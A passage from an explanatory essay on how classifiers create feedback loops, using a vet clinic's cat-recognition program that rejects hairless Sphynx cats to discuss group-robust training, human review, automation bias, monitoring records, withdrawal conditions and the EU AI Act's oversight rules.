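| | SCER | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| Zaazou and Thomas | Ordinary training | 88.8% | 72.6% |
| | New last layer | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| | Averaged backgrounds | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| Zaazou and Thomas, no mismatched birds in training | Ordinary training | 61.7% | 23.8% |
| | Averaged backgrounds | 94.2% | 91.8% |

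Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 91.4 percent in one source and 78.6 percent in another, so the details of training matter a great deal, and comparisons are safest within one source. The averages differ too, partly because Kirichenko and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training pictures, most of which have matching backgrounds. Both repairs lower this weighted average by about 4 points, so a company that advertises its average accuracy would see the repaired classifier as a worse product.

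The results without mismatched birds are the most striking, because developers often have no examples of the rare case. Some of the gain came from the pasted pictures themselves, since a network trained on the same pictures with ordinary labels reached 71.4 percent on its worst group.

This method would not help the Sphynx. Zaazou and Thomas say it works only when the shortcut is separate from the object, as a lake is separate from a duck. Fur is part of the cat, so the developers would still need pictures of hairless cats.

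Even at the best scores in the table, the classifier misclassifies about 7 or 8 percent of the group it does worst on. At that rate, it would still reject one or two of the town's 20 Sphynxes.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A classifier can also abstain, passing a case to a person instead of deciding. The usual rule is to abstain when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of a check. If a mistake costs the clinic £20 and a receptionist's check costs £2, the program should send the receptionist any photo for which its chance of error is above 10 percent.

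The program has to estimate that chance itself, and its estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose blankets half hide 80 of the town's 980 furred cats, and the program gives each of those 80 a 70 percent chance of being a cat. It passes them all to the receptionist. It gives each of the 20 Sphynxes a 2 percent chance of being a cat, so it estimates its chance of error as 2 percent and rejects all 20 itself. It is right about 900 of the 920 cats it decides alone, an accuracy of 97.8 percent, which is slightly worse than the 98 percent it had before it could abstain.

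Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found a similar problem in real classifiers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), they tested abstention on five datasets, including Waterbirds. Abstaining usually raised average accuracy on the remaining cases, but it often widened the gaps between groups and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst group. It raised accuracy more evenly across groups when the classifiers were trained with group DRO, so abstention works better in addition to such training than in place of it.

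A clinic could instead send every rejected animal to the receptionist, however confident the program is. This would catch the Sphynxes, and few patients would need the check. A lender that refuses most of its applicants might find this too expensive, but it could still send a random sample of refusals to a person.

### Changing how people use the classifier

Not every classifier needs further safeguards. Fybish and Susnjak propose using a grid to rate a model as low, medium or high on how strongly it changes its surroundings and on how serious the consequences are. The cat program would rate low on both in a phone's photo app, but higher in the clinics.

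#### A manual route that costs no more

The clinic could let the receptionist open a feline record with one click, with no fee, form or delay for the owner. This blocks refusal, and it weakens adaptation because the owner no longer has a reason to buy a fur jacket. Ease matters because owners who have to argue or wait may give up, as some passport applicants might when the photo checker rejects their photos.

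The receptionist also has to be willing to disagree with the program. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45.5 percent. Even experts often followed a wrong suggestion, though the radiologists may have been less careful than usual because no patient's care depended on their answers.

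Something similar may happen in offices. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which affected the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This shows that a right to overrule a program may go almost unused. It doesn't prove that the clerks deferred to the program, because they may have agreed with most of the results.

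The clinic can reduce this problem by having the receptionist enter the species before the program shows its answer. If the two answers differed, someone would look again. This would use up some of the time the program was meant to save. The clinic could also occasionally show staff a wrong answer on a test photo and count how many correct it.

#### A record of every rejection

The clinic should also keep the photo, the program's answer and the person's final decision for every animal, including those it turns away. This blocks part of the recording route by keeping rejected animals in the data, although the record alone doesn't help any owner.

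Someone has to read the record and look at groups separately. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital monitoring systems that do this instead of tracking one overall score. These systems depend on strong assumptions about what causes what, and may require a study before monitoring starts. Without them, hospitals can't tell whether a fall in the number of Sphynx patients comes from the program, a change in fashion or a new clinic nearby.

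A technique called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection is meant to distinguish changes that a model causes from other changes. But it requires the institution to deliberately misclassify some incoming cases, which would be unacceptable in a hospital and hard to justify in a vet's clinic.

The record will also leave out owners who stay away. If breeders tell buyers that the clinics don't accept Sphynxes, rejections will fall, and a manager may see this as an improvement.

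#### A fixed reference set with the rare cases in it

The company can test every new version on a fixed set of photos, for example 300 furred cats, 300 hairless cats and 300 other animals. The fur rule will misclassify every hairless cat in the set, however few hairless cats are left in the town. This testing interrupts the recording route as long as the company refuses to release a version that fails on any group.

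Developers can spoil such a set by using it too often. If they keep adjusting the program until it passes, they may fit it to those 900 photos without improving it on others. The set would also be useful for retraining the last layer, but photos used for retraining can't provide a fair test, so the company should divide the set in two. The set also includes only the rare cases that someone thought of, so one assembled before breeders created the lykoi would have no sparsely coated cats.

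Old cases can also go out of date when the predictions are about people. Records of patients from before a hospital used the radiotherapy model would show that its ability to rank patients had not improved, but not that more patients were dying under the new policy.

#### Labels from an independent source

The clinic can block the recording route by having a vet record every animal's species without seeing the program's answer. This fails if the vet sees the answer first, as the mammography experiment suggests, or if only animals with a feline record reach the vet.

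A few true labels, collected independently of the program, can correct an estimate based on many of its predictions. Fybish and Susnjak mention a method for this called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the program labels 90 percent of 10,000 patients as cats. A vet examines a random 500 and finds 10 more cats among them than the program did, a difference of 2 percentage points. The clinic can then estimate that 92 percent of its patients are cats. The vet's sample would contain few Sphynxes, however, so the clinic would need a larger one to estimate the program's accuracy on them.

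When a prediction changes someone's treatment, an independent observer can't undo its effect on the outcome. A doctor who had never heard of the coma model would still record that the patients it assessed had died. Besides running randomised tests, an institution can set aside a group of people whose care the model never influences (a hold-out set) and retrain the model only on their outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak warn that this may mean denying some patients a treatment that the model recommends.

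#### A condition for withdrawal

Before the clinics start using the program, they can state what would make them stop. They might agree to withdraw it if it rejects more than 5 percent of the hairless cats in the reference set, or if the number of hairless patients falls by a fifth. Withdrawing the program stops new harm through refusal, treatment and recording. By making the condition public, the clinics also warn other companies not to build feeders and price lists that depend on the program.

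The condition has to take effect early, because recovery is slower than decline. In the population model, the hairless cats need about four generations to recover if everyone stops using the fur rule after one generation, and about twelve if everyone stops after three.

Withdrawal conditions can fail for ordinary reasons. The clinics may have dismissed the staff who did the job before. The company may argue that the cats declined for other reasons, or ask for a looser limit. It helps if someone other than the company measures the result and has the power to stop the program.

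### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)", and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and the article mentions the danger of relying on the output automatically. Under Article 26, the organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

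Many systems used to select job applicants, mark students' work or estimate a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but a program that identifies cats at a vet's front desk does not.

These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

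Article 15(4) mainly addresses the recording route. It would apply to a credit model that keeps learning from the loans it approved. It does not cover a model that never learns after its release, even if the model's low scores cause some of the defaults it predicts. Whether the wording covers a company that trains a new version each year and sells it as a separate product is open to dispute.

Article 14 applies whether or not a system keeps learning, but it relies on people who are willing to disagree with its output. A lender could give its staff an override button that almost none of them use.
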